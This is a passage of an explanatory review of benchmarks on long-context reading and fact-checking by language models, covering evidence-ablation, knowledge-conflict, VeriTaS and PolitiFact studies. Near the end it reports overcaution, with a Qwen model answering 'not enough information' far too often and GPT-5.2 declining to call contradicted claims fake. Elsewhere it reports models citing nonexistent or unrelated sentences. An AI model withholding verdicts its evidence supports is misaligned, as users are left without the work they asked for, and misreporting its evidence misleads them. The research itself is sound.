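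The leading models differ clearly on harder tests. In one, MRCR v2, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as requests for eight poems on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce a particular response, such as the fifth poem. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison from March, lists scores for the version with eight such requests. Claude Opus 4.6 got 76 percent at a million tokens, GPT-5.4 got 36.6 percent between 512,000 and a million, and Gemini 3 Pro got 24.5 percent at a million. All three had million-token windows. The earlier GPT-5.2 had scored 98.2 percent on prompts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but its window was 256,000 tokens, so it could not be tested beyond that length.

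GraphWalks, which requires more reasoning, fills the window with a list of links between points in a network. In one part, the model has to name the points it reaches after a given number of steps from a starting point. Agentpedia, a site that covers model releases, reports that in Anthropic's own tests in June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored an F1 of 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. These are averages of five trials at the highest effort setting, according to jc-aiwiki. In a simpler part, which asks only for the points that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. So at this length the best models of mid-2026 could look up a single fact almost perfectly, but still made errors when the answer depended on a chain of facts. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model, says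 that it "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long tasks, which may be true when it can take notes.

A checker often has to connect several facts. To see that the scooter statistic is unsound, a model has to connect the memo to the categories in the injury report, and those categories to the regulator's billing figures. Models released since June have probably improved on the GraphWalks scores, but performance on a list of links is only limited evidence of performance on news stories.

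*LC-Eval* (Jubair, Omayrah and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether a model can check an article against its source. The model reads a book and has to say which of up to five claims in a paragraph are true. The English texts average about 58,000 words. The false claims use only people and relationships from the book, so an unfamiliar name doesn't give them away. However, GPT-4o wrote the claims from summaries of the books, so they concern things a summary would mention, which are probably easier to find than a footnote about how a hospital codes its injuries.

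### When the model finds the passage but doesn't use it

A wrong citation suggests that a model didn't use the text, but doesn't prove it. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *L-CiteEval*, had models from 2024 answer questions about long texts and cite the passages behind each statement. They found that the models differed much less in their answers than in their citations, and concluded that open models rely more on stored knowledge than on the text. Qwen2-57B scored 94 out of 100 for its answers on a needle test but only 16 for its citations. But the answer in that test is a sentence that the testers planted in the text, so Qwen2-57B probably read it and then cited something else.

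A better test is to delete the evidence and see whether the verdict changes. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim and a document, and asked for a verdict and the sentences that supported it. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, and did this four times. The full document supported or refuted every claim, but once the evidence is gone, the right verdict is "not enough information".

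The models often didn't change their verdicts after the evidence was deleted. For the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, Llama-3-8B still answered "supported" after the sentence saying so was deleted, and cited an unrelated sentence. On claims from FEVER, GPT-4o-mini began with an accuracy of 87 percent. It kept 45 percent of that accuracy after the first deletion and 22 percent after the fourth. Llama-3.1-8B kept 56 and 32 percent of its initial accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept 25 and 2 percent.

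The figures after one deletion exaggerate the problem, because several sentences in a Wikipedia article may support the same claim, and a model that finds a second one is right to keep its verdict. After four deletions there should be little support left, so the 22 and 32 percent are better evidence that these two models were judging from memory. All the models are small ones from 2024 and 2025.

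Ordinary training made things worse. Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER claims with their evidence, which raised its accuracy from 83 to 96 percent. After four deletions, it still had 89 percent of that accuracy. The training set contained no claims labeled "not enough information", so the model never saw an example of abstaining. That explains why it kept giving verdicts, but not why they were still correct. By the usual measure, this was one of the best checkers in the study, although it hardly needed the documents. Stored knowledge also inflates scores on any test whose claims are older than the model's cutoff.

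A model can also make the opposite mistake and follow bad evidence over correct stored knowledge. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on both problems. They first asked each model for its verdict several times without evidence, and counted it as confident if the verdict was always the same. They then supplied accurate evidence if the verdict was wrong and false evidence if it was right. GPT-4o had produced the false evidence by swapping names in real evidence or reversing its meaning. They also collected true claims about events after the models' cutoffs, kept those that the models had rejected without evidence, and asked again with an accurate source. The table shows how often five of the models ended up with the right verdict.

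| Model | Confident and right, then false evidence | Confident and wrong, then true evidence | New event, then true evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 72% | 41% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 25% | 56% |
| Llama3-8B | 30% | 31% | 97% |

The middle column shows that each of the five models accepted corrections from good sources less than half the time. Models were easier to correct when their earlier verdicts had varied. In those cases, for example, DeepSeek-v3 changed 67 percent of its wrong verdicts.

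The last column matters most for news. Gemini 2.5 Flash was given an accurate report of the event and still rejected about three quarters of the true claims. A model like this could read the fire department's log for Quay Street and still call a report of the fire false. Llama3-8B's 97 percent is less impressive than it looks, because every claim in this group was true and a model that accepts every claim would score 100. Its low score against false evidence suggests that it accepts some things too readily, though it also resisted most corrections.

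Larger models handled these conflicts better. Sun and colleagues scored the Llama3 models by adding the rate of accepting true evidence to the rate of resisting false evidence and subtracting 1, so random guessing would score zero. The two smallest models scored below zero, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.50. The models of late 2026 are much more capable, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

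### When should stored knowledge win?

Deng and colleagues want a model to drop its verdict when the evidence is removed, while Sun and colleagues give credit to a model that relies on its stored knowledge when the evidence is false. Which is better depends on what the user wants to know. If an editor asks whether the injury report supports the 40 percent figure, stored knowledge can only do harm, because a "supported" verdict based on the model's memory of similar statistics gives no information about the report.

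If the question is whether the claim is true, stored knowledge can help, and a little probability shows when. Suppose that stored knowledge gives the right verdict with probability m and the evidence points to the right verdict with probability q, that their errors are independent, and that the only verdicts are "supported" and "refuted". When the two disagree, exactly one is right. The evidence is the right one in a fraction

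q(1 − m) / (q(1 − m) + m(1 − q))

of these cases, which is more than half whenever q is greater than m. So the model should follow whichever is more often right.

Take Qwen3-32B's 64 percent on FEVEROUS without evidence. If its sources are right 90 percent of the time, it should side with them, because they will be right in 84 percent of disagreements. For a well-known fact that the model gets right 98 percent of the time, the same sources will be right in only 16 percent of disagreements, and the model should suspect that it has found a parody or a garbled page. For last Tuesday's fire the model has no stored knowledge worth defending. The same is true of facts that change, such as who holds an office, if they changed after the cutoff. (Documents can also contradict one another, which this rule doesn't cover.)

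A model has to judge how reliable its own memory is, and its confidence is a poor guide. Sun and colleagues found that DeepSeek-v3 gave the same verdict every time on 93 percent of claims, and about a third of those verdicts were wrong. Consistency was still somewhat useful in their method, which asks for a verdict five times without the evidence and five times with it, and uses the answer from memory only if the answers without evidence are more consistent by a set margin. They scored the method on the average of its accuracy with true evidence and its accuracy with false evidence. With Llama3-8B, it reached 62 percent, against 58 for the best competing method. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reached 58 percent and a competitor reached 62. These are small gains for ten calls per claim, and I think it would often be more useful to report both the verdict based on the sources and the verdict the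 model gives without them.

### What helps, and by how much

The easiest remedy is to put the evidence at the start of the window. In the FEVEROUS results above, moving the evidence from the middle to the start raised the worst-case accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.52 to 0.69, and that of Qwen3-32B from 0.76 to 0.80. The start was at least as good as the end for all three models in the table. However, this requires knowing which passage is the evidence. In practice, that means ranking the documents and putting the best matches first, which doesn't help if the evidence is in a memo that ranks low.

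Another common suggestion is to make the model quote the relevant passages before it gives a verdict. The support for this is indirect. Rechecking extracted passages against the whole claim helped in Dey and Collomosse's experiment, but mostly by undoing damage from splitting the claim. Quotation has a clear practical benefit, though, because a simple program can confirm that the quoted words are in the document. This would catch the nonexistent sentences that models in Deng and colleagues' test cited when they ran out of evidence. It wouldn't catch a real quotation that has nothing to do with the claim. For that, a checker can use the deletion test, which requires a second call to the model with the quoted passage removed. If the verdict doesn't change, either the documents contain more evidence or the model isn't using the documents.

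Splitting the corpus into batches reduces dilution. With d = 5, dividing the 10,000 documents from the formula into 100 batches of 100 raises the right document's share from 0.015 to 0.60 within its batch. If the model picks the best document from each batch and then compares the 100 winners, the share is 0.60 again, and the model has read only 1 percent more text. The closest measured result comes from the shortlist of 256 passages inside BlockSearch. The shortlist alone raised recall@1 at the largest size from 0.2 to 18.8 percent on MS MARCO, and from 0.5 to 78.5 percent on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia where embedding search got 79.5 percent. The model needs the option to return nothing for a batch, or 99 of the batches will produce a wrong document. If the memo and the injury report are in different batches, neither batch looks suspicious, so the final step should read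 all the candidates together.

The remaining choice is between retrieval and reading. Gollapudi and colleagues estimate that keeping a corpus ready in a model's memory takes about a thousand times as much space as a vector index. But retrieval can miss relevant text, and vector search does badly on LIMIT, a test that uses short biographies. With 10,000 biographies, the modified BlockSearch found a correct one for 13.5 percent of questions, compared with 2.9 percent for embedding search.

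A sensible compromise is to retrieve generously and then read the retrieved documents in full. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Faithful*, compared two small checkers that mark unsupported words in an answer. One could read 32,000 tokens, while the other could read only 8,000 and had to cut off the rest of the document in 95 percent of cases. On 337 documents averaging 17,500 tokens, the longer window raised recall of unsupported text from 0.06 to 0.55. However, blind truncation is easy to beat, and a model had inserted the errors. The longer-window checker's F1 of 0.50 also implies that more than half of its alarms were false. Han and colleagues' comparison is a fairer guide to the gain over good retrieval, and it found that whole documents added only about four points of F1.

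Developers can also train a model to use its evidence. In *SynClaimEval*, Elaraby and Maheswari (2025) trained models on machine-written claims about long documents. The gains in accuracy were modest and uneven, but the models' explanations supported their verdicts better. Deng and colleagues developed REAL, a training method that shows the model each claim twice, first with the complete document and then with the evidence missing, so that the correct answer becomes "not enough information". They first had three other models look for extra supporting sentences to make sure the second document lacked support.

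With this training, Llama-3.1-8B kept 1 percent of its accuracy after one deletion, while the ordinary fine-tuned version kept 89 percent. Its accuracy on FEVER with the evidence present was almost the same as the ordinary version's (95.7 percent against 96.2). On ClimateFEVER, whose evidence is a set of isolated sentences, accuracy fell from 84 to 75 percent, but the share of claims for which the model gave the right verdict and cited a correct piece of evidence rose from 62 to 69 percent.

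## How well do language models detect false news and posts?

A model asked whether the Marren County paragraph is false news, with no documents to check it against, can judge whether it reads like real reporting and whether a 40 percent rise sounds plausible. It can also compare the claims with its stored knowledge or, if it has a search tool, look for evidence. Researchers report all of these methods as "misinformation detection", but the results can be very different. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 1,000 claims from early 2026, and the model's error was two and a half times as large without search as with it.

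### Judging by style

A program that judges style learns the marks of careless or sensational writing, such as emotional language and missing sources. These marks help only while false texts have them more often than true ones. The Marren County case is hard for such a program even without AI-written text, because the false statistic is in a sober paragraph that names its source, while the correction is in an anonymous post that reads like a rumour.

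Language models weaken the signal further, since they can write a false article in the style of a good newspaper. For *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for 5,880 false or misleading articles on 60 topics from recent news, half of them invented and half distorted versions of accurate articles. GPT-5.2 then rated how authoritative each article's sourcing looked, using only the text and a prompt tuned to agree with human annotators. Separately, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for support for the claims. The two results were largely unrelated, so impressive sourcing was almost no help in judging whether an article's claims were true.

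The sourcing ratings rose with the share of named people and organisations that really existed. In the invented articles, the real names were mostly institutions such as the Federal Reserve, and the made-up names were mostly experts and press contacts. Looking up the quoted expert would therefore expose many of these articles. It would work less well on the distorted articles, which often kept the original's real sources. In one batch of those, 83 percent of the claims still had support, about 14 points less than in the accurate originals. Huang and colleagues did not run a style-based detector, so these results are only indirect evidence that one would fail.

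People still screen by appearance because checking the facts costs more. Writing an article cost 1.5 cents on average, and checking one by web search cost 18 cents. A newsroom or platform that can't check everything will tend to start with articles that look credible and alarming, so convincing fakes can use up the checkers' time.

### A benchmark made from published fact-checks

Rothermel and colleagues' VeriTaS avoids several problems of older tests. It contains 25,000 real-world claims in 54 languages, with 1,000 for each quarter from the start of 2020 to March 2026. All had been examined by one or more of 104 professional fact-checking organisations. Many of the claims come with an image or video. The developers have committed to adding new quarters until at least the end of 2028.

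Each claim has a reference score from −1 (clearly false or misleading) to 1 (sound), with 0 meaning not enough information. This score is the lowest of up to three ratings: whether any image or video shows what the claim says it shows, whether the statement is true, and whether it leaves out context that changes its meaning. A system's error is the average squared difference between its scores and the reference scores. Answering 0 every time gives an error of about 1, because nearly all the reference scores are close to −1 or 1. Scoring a claim −1 when its reference score is 1 gives a squared difference of 2² = 4, so one such mistake in 40 answers gives an error of 0.1 if the rest are perfect. Rothermel and colleagues regard 0.1 as a reasonable limit for acceptable fact-checking.

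Fact-checking organisations use different ratings, such as "half true" and "three Pinocchios", so the developers created the reference scores by having four language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and a Gemini model) read each published fact-check and score the claim. They averaged the four scores and dropped any claim on which the scores differed by more than 1. When people scored 204 of the claims by the same procedure, the squared difference from the models' average was only 0.034. This is good evidence that the models interpreted the fact-checks correctly, though it doesn't show that the fact-checks were right.

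Dropping disputed claims probably makes the test a little easier. It removed 0.9 percent of the original claims and about 10 percent of the rewritten ones described below. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick are also among the systems tested, which could have favoured them, but neither did especially well.

Fact-checkers mostly write about falsehoods, and only about 0.3 percent of the published reviews yielded a true claim. So that true claims would make up half the benchmark, GPT-5.2 and a Gemini model rewrote false claims into true ones using the fact-checkers' explanations. For example, a claim that everybody over 60 in Britain gets a free television licence might become one about people over 75 who receive Pension Credit.

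Rewritten sentences could have a recognisable style, which would let a system score well without checking anything. Rothermel and colleagues tested for this by comparing models' results on 300 rewritten claims with their results on all 147 original true ones. GPT-5.2 had a smaller error on the rewritten claims (0.46 against 0.58) but got fewer verdicts right (66 percent against 71 percent). Gemini 3 Pro's error was about the same on both. Neither model had a consistent advantage on the rewritten claims, although a developer who trained a system to spot them might still find one.

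### Results with and without search

The table gives the errors on the 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, which is later than any of the models' training data. With search, a model could make up to five Google queries and use only pages published before the claim. DEFAME and Loki are specialised fact-checking systems that run on top of a language model.

| System | Without search | With search | With search, true claims | With search, false claims |
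|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.202 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.632 | 0.275 | 0.371 | 0.173 |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 0.887 | 0.318 | 0.393 | 0.240 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 0.544 | 0.166 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.675 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.438 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.636 | 0.388 | 0.643 | 0.132 |
| GPT-4o | 0.826 | 0.841 | 1.362 | 0.333 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.943 | 0.863 | 1.032 | 0.707 |
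| DEFAME with Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.282 | 0.440 | 0.123 |
| DEFAME with Gemini 3 Flash | – | 0.450 | 0.507 | 0.391 |
| DEFAME with Gemma 4 | – | 0.465 | 0.491 | 0.441 |
| Loki with Gemma 4 | – | 1.109 | 0.892 | 1.336 |
| Loki with Gemini 3 Flash | – | 1.487 | 2.821 | 0.151 |
| Loki with Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 1.638 | 3.195 | 0.080 |

No system scored as low as 0.1. The best score, 0.183, is what a system would get if it completely reversed one answer in 22 and got the rest exactly right. Search helped six of the eight models a great deal, but it did little for Llama 4 Maverick (2025) and nothing for GPT-4o (2024). The specialised systems did worse than the same models with a plain search tool. Loki with Claude Opus 4.6 rated nearly all the true claims false.

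Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, did about as well as GPT-5.2 and better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, both much larger proprietary models. This is useful for a newsroom that wants to run a checker on its own computers. But Gemma's error was twice that of Claude Opus 4.6, and it missed more false claims than most of the other leading models.

Squared error penalizes extreme wrong answers more than cautious ones, which affects the ranking. Without search, Gemini 3 Flash correctly classified 81 percent of the claims as false, uncertain or true, compared with only 62 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude still had the smaller error because its wrong answers were less extreme. The ranking also changes with the type of claim. On text-only claims, with search, Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest squared error at 0.158, ahead of Claude at 0.196.

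The balance between true and false claims matters even more. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 0.049 on false claims and 1.210 on true ones, because it called so many true claims false. If the test had kept the fact-checkers' mix, in which 0.3 percent of claims were true, the model's overall error would have been about 0.05, which would have looked excellent. In a newspaper article where nine out of ten claims are true, the same errors on each type of claim would average about 1.09, which is worse than answering "not enough information" every time.

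Rothermel and colleagues also tested the models without search on 2,500 claims spread across all the quarters. After the models' knowledge cutoffs, the average error rose from roughly 0.6 to more than 0.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7. The growing share of videos doesn't explain the increase, since the error rose on text-only claims too. A model's score on old claims is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do on this week's news.

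The newest models in this test date from early 2026, and their successors probably make fewer errors. Testing those successors fairly requires newer claims, because the knowledge cutoffs of GPT-6 Astra and the current Claude models fall after the first quarter of 2026.

### Old answers to new claims

A model may not need new information to check a claim that appeared after its cutoff. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 English claims from the last quarter of 2025 and had six models write a fact-check of each from memory. They compared the evidence in each model's version with that in the published fact-check. If the two were close on three similarity measures, they counted the claim as *contaminated*, meaning the model could probably settle it from stored knowledge.

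Between 17 and 29 percent of the claims were contaminated, depending on the model. GPT-5.2, whose training cutoff is August 2025, had the lowest share. Qwen3.5-122B had the highest, but its cutoff is unknown, so its training data may include some of the claims.

Some of the contaminated claims were about old facts. One was that Ronald Reagan signed a law in 1986 requiring emergency rooms to treat people regardless of immigration status. Another was that an English town cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which happened in Scarborough in 2022. Others needed a combination of old facts. A claim that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028 conflicts with his birth in 2006 and the minimum age of 30 for senators. (Strictly, that shows only that he couldn't serve. Somebody can announce a campaign for an office he is too young to hold.)

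He and colleagues then had the models check the claims with web search, using DEFAME. All six had a lower macro F1 on uncontaminated claims, by 2 to 11 points, although the drops for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were small enough to be chance. Gemini 3 Flash fell the most, from 0.61 to 0.50, which took it from first place to fourth. Stored knowledge apparently helps a model search as well, since Gemini 3 Pro switched to a new line of inquiry 1.2 times per contaminated claim, compared with 1.5 times on the others. But well-known facts also tend to have more pages about them, so some of the gap may arise because evidence about them is easier to find.

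On the 154 claims that were not contaminated for any of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best macro F1, at 0.56, and Gemini 3 Flash had the best accuracy, at 64 percent. Since 68 percent of these claims were false, answering "refuted" every time would have been more accurate than any of the six models, although its macro F1 would have been only 0.27. The models themselves may be better than these scores suggest, because DEFAME made all three models it ran on perform worse in the VeriTaS test.

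Contamination is a problem when measuring how well a checker finds and uses evidence, though a reader who wants to know about the walrus has no reason to mind that the model already knew the answer.

### The AVeriTeC contests

The FEVER 8 contest in 2025 used new claims of the same kind as those in AVeriTeC, an older collection of 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Ullrich and Drchal won with a score of 0.33, and the runners-up scored 0.27 and 0.25. FEVER 8 remains the latest contest on text claims, because *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) replaced them with claims that combine images and text.

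Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* that the 2024 winner scored 0.63. The organisers changed the scoring in 2025, so the drop to 0.33 does not mean that checkers got worse. Both scores require sound evidence as well as the right verdict, but the old method matched the wording of a system's evidence against what human annotators found, while a language model now judges whether the evidence covers the same points. Ullrich and Drchal list both scores for the 2025 entries. Under the old method, the organisers' baseline would have come first with 0.50 and the actual winner fifth with 0.41. A known flaw of the old method was that a system could raise its score by repeating evidence.

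Scores for the verdict alone are much higher, but they should be compared with the score from giving the same verdict every time. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists an accuracy of 75 percent on AVeriTeC's development claims for HerO, a system built on Llama-3.1-70B. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that always answering "refuted" would score 66 percent on its sample of 100 AVeriTeC claims. Models may also have seen the development claims in training, since the newest is from October 2020, before the training cutoff of any current model. He and colleagues found stronger signs of contamination in these claims than in their own for all six models.

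### Recycled hoaxes, statistics and breaking news

Models do best on hoaxes that have circulated before. Their stored knowledge often includes the answer, and a search may find an existing fact-check, so the model mostly has to match the claim to it. This is why models scored high when they received summaries of PolitiFact's articles. But when a hoax returns with a new date or place, the model may not notice that the old fact-check still applies.

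Statistics are harder, even though a checker can often look them up. In 2025, CheckThat!, an annual set of fact-checking contests, had a task on claims that involve numbers or dates. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) reports a best macro F1 of 0.60 in English, 0.50 in Spanish and 0.96 in Arabic. The Arabic score is high partly because every Arabic claim was either true or false, while the other two languages had a third label, "conflicting", for claims that are partly right. The best English system was not significantly better than a baseline that the benchmark's developers had published the year before.

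The 2026 task used new test claims and also scored how well systems ranked written chains of reasoning, so its results are not directly comparable. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) describes two methods entered in the task, both built on small models and both with a macro F1 of 0.59 in English. The method that did better on conflicting claims had an F1 of 0.18 on them, compared with 0.70 on true claims and 0.88 on false ones.

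The scooter statistic, which matches its source but misleads, is closest to the "conflicting" group. Only 192 of the 25,000 claims in VeriTaS are in that group because they leave out important context, so a good score on VeriTaS is weak evidence that a checker would catch the problem in Marren County.

A checker also has to find the document a number came from. In another 2026 CheckThat! task, systems had to identify the scientific study mentioned in a post. *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes the winning system among 37 teams, which scored 0.76. A system that always ranked the right study first would score 1, and one that always ranked it second would score 0.5.

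Breaking news is the hardest kind of news to test models on. VeriTaS allows only evidence older than the claim, which resembles checking a story in the first hour after an event. In one way this is stricter than real checking, because a real checker could wait for the next day's reports. But VeriTaS includes only claims that professionals managed to settle, so it leaves out the stories that nobody could confirm. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) makes a related criticism of FEVER, FEVEROUS and AVeriTeC, which all provide clean and complete evidence.

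For a report like the one on the Quay Street fire, the biggest danger is probably that a model will call true claims false. Even with search, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had errors three to five times as large on true claims as on false ones. Claude Opus 4.6, however, had slightly smaller errors on true claims. An editor choosing a checker for breaking news should compare a model's errors on true and false claims before looking at its overall score.

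## Do better sources help more than better models?

An editor who wants a more accurate checker can use a stronger model or give the model better documents. In the best-known comparison of the two, better documents improved accuracy far more, but those documents contained the answers. In tests where the documents don't contain the answers, good evidence helps less and the choice of model matters more.

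### The PolitiFact experiment

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, all from 2024 or early 2025. The models had to predict PolitiFact's ratings of 6,137 claims it checked between 2007 and October 2024. PolitiFact uses six ratings: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false, and "pants on fire", which means false and ridiculous. A model could also answer "not enough information".

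In one version of the test, the model received only the claim and the name of whoever made it. In the other, it also received summaries of PolitiFact articles. GPT-3.5 had summarised about 24,500 of these articles, and a vector search picked the three, six or nine summaries closest to the claim. The table gives macro F1 for some of the models.

| Model | Claim only | Claim and six summaries |
|---|---|---|
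| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o with search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Picking one of the six ratings at random would score about 0.16, so the smallest models did no better than chance when they had only the claim. The six-rating scale explains part of this, because a model can correctly label a claim false and still lose the point for not calling it ridiculous. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-3, a much older model, was right on nearly 70 percent of PolitiFact claims when it only had to choose between true and false.

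Reasoning modes helped little. Three of the four reasoning models beat the standard models they were compared with, by 0.06 on average, and the fourth did 0.03 worse. Web search improved GPT-4o by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini by 0.35, but both Gemini models did slightly worse with search than without it.

With the summaries, every model scored between 0.80 and 0.92 except the two smallest Llama models, so a weak model can fail even with excellent documents. More material didn't always help, since GPT-4o mini did worse with both summaries and live search than with summaries alone.

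DeVerna and colleagues concluded that access to the right information limits these models more than how they reason over it.

### What the search models cited

The benefit of search depended on what it found. GPT-4o with search included a link in 64 percent of its answers, and 46 percent of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and the reasoning version gave none, which probably explains why search didn't help them.

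The GPT models cited PolitiFact most often. FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press, CNN and government sites such as cdc.gov were also among their most cited sources. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate the reliability of news sites, considers most of these sources sound. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center reports that nearly 99 percent of the rated sources the models cited were "generally credible".

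The cited sites also leaned left, even when DeVerna and colleagues left PolitiFact out. Their measure of political lean is based on who shared links to a site on Twitter between 2011 and 2022. It runs from −1 (only Democrats shared the site) to 1 (only Republicans did), and PolitiFact is at about −0.3. The measure describes a site's audience, not the accuracy or slant of its articles, so a government health page would count as left-leaning if mostly Democrats had shared it. DeVerna and colleagues leave open whether the lean comes from the models, their search systems, or a tendency of reliable sites to have left-leaning audiences.

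### Looking up a ruling

Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. For example, one article in the archive checks the claim that every McDonald's french fry comes from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland, and its summary would end with "(PolitiFact verdict: False)".

The database also held the articles on the claims in the test. The search put the right summary in the top three for 96 percent of claims and in the top six for 98 percent. A model therefore only had to match the claim to the right summary and repeat that summary's verdict. Even so, DeepSeek-V3 rated only 85 percent of the claims correctly when it had six summaries.

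This is useful for recycled hoaxes. A fact-checking organisation with a large archive could answer them with a cheap model, since GPT-4o mini did almost as well as GPT-4o. But the experiment doesn't show that a model can reach a ruling from raw sources. It also can't show that reasoning is a minor limit, because the task required hardly any reasoning.

GPT-4o's large gain from web search probably has the same explanation, since it often linked to the ruling. It gained nothing from search in the VeriTaS test described earlier, where the search tool returned only pages published before the claim, which would usually exclude any fact-check of it. The two tests used different claims and search tools, so the comparison is only suggestive.

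For a claim that no one has rated, such as the Marren County statistic, the system would supply rulings on other claims. The prompt told the models to answer "not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant, but DeVerna and colleagues found that in the few cases where the search had missed the right summary, the models often gave a rating anyway. In some of those cases a summary of a similar claim may have been enough to support a rating, but a newsroom should still expect this kind of checker to give ratings that its documents don't support.

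### Evidence without the ruling

Running the test again on the same articles without the verdicts would show how much of the improvement came from the verdicts. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *From Articles to Premises*. They took 13,106 PolitiFact articles, deleted the sentences that stated the verdict, and extracted evidence from the rest. One method kept the sentences in which the journalist had linked to a source. Another had a model rewrite those sentences to make sense on their own. A third had a model choose and rewrite the key evidence from the whole article.

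The third method gave the best results. With that evidence, Llama-3.3-70B had a macro F1 of 0.42 on five ratings, compared with 0.10 for always giving the most common rating. It scored 0.81 on a simpler task that left out "half true" and grouped the other ratings into true and false. In DeVerna and colleagues' test, Llama 3.2 90B, a model of similar size, scored 0.84 on six ratings when the summaries included the verdict. So removing the verdict seems to halve the score when the model has to choose among five or six ratings.

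The missing verdict doesn't explain all of that drop. The models also had less to read, because Sahitaj and colleagues' articles had fewer than four linked sentences on average, and the third method could extract no more sentences than that from each article. But professional fact-checkers had already found this evidence and judged it relevant, an advantage that a checker working from raw sources would not have.

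In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested different models on the same evidence. They gave each model 300 claims from AVeriTeC with the evidence that human annotators had collected, written as questions and answers and mixed with passages collected for other claims. The prompt did not include the verdict. The sample contained 105 supported claims, 105 refuted, 45 without enough information and 45 with conflicting evidence.

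| Model | Right verdicts out of 300 | "Supported", "refuted" or "conflicting" verdicts | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% |

The smallest model got the most claims right. The larger Qwen model was slightly more accurate when it gave a definite verdict, but it answered "not enough information" for 151 claims, about three times as many as it should have. All four are small open models, and Pavlíček and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning and compressed them to save memory, so the ranking may not apply to commercial systems. However, excessive caution isn't limited to small models. *LiveFact* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 often declined to call a claim fake when the evidence it was given directly contradicted the claim.

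Pavlíček and colleagues also tried using more computation on each claim. Asking the 9B model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict raised its score from 186 to 196. Another procedure, in which some calls proposed evidence and another audited it, scored 195 with similar computation when its verdicts replaced the model's own wherever the audit allowed one. These gains are small compared with the 114 claims that the 9B model got wrong when asked once. It did worst on claims with conflicting evidence, getting 7 of 45 right, and the larger Qwen model got only one right.

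Models do much better when they only have to judge whether a document supports a statement. *PaperAsk* (2025) tested models on checking claims against particular scientific papers. They failed on 1 to 3 percent of the claims when the prompt contained the paper's full text. When people used the chatbots' web pages and supplied only links to the papers, the failure rate was 12 to 18 percent with three claims at a time, and GPT-5 failed on 72 percent with ten. The chatbots sometimes stopped reading after the abstract or introduction, and they searched for other pages instead of keeping to the linked paper. Pasting in the document therefore helps a lot with this task, and it costs nothing if the user already has the document.

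### The documents that fact-checkers used

WatClaimCheck, a 2022 dataset, pairs claims with their *premise articles*, the sources that professional fact-checkers consulted before writing their reviews. Fact-checking tests normally ask for a verdict, but in a 2026 CheckThat! task, systems received the professionals' verdict along with the claim and its premise articles. They had to write the full fact-checking article, including the reasoning behind the verdict.

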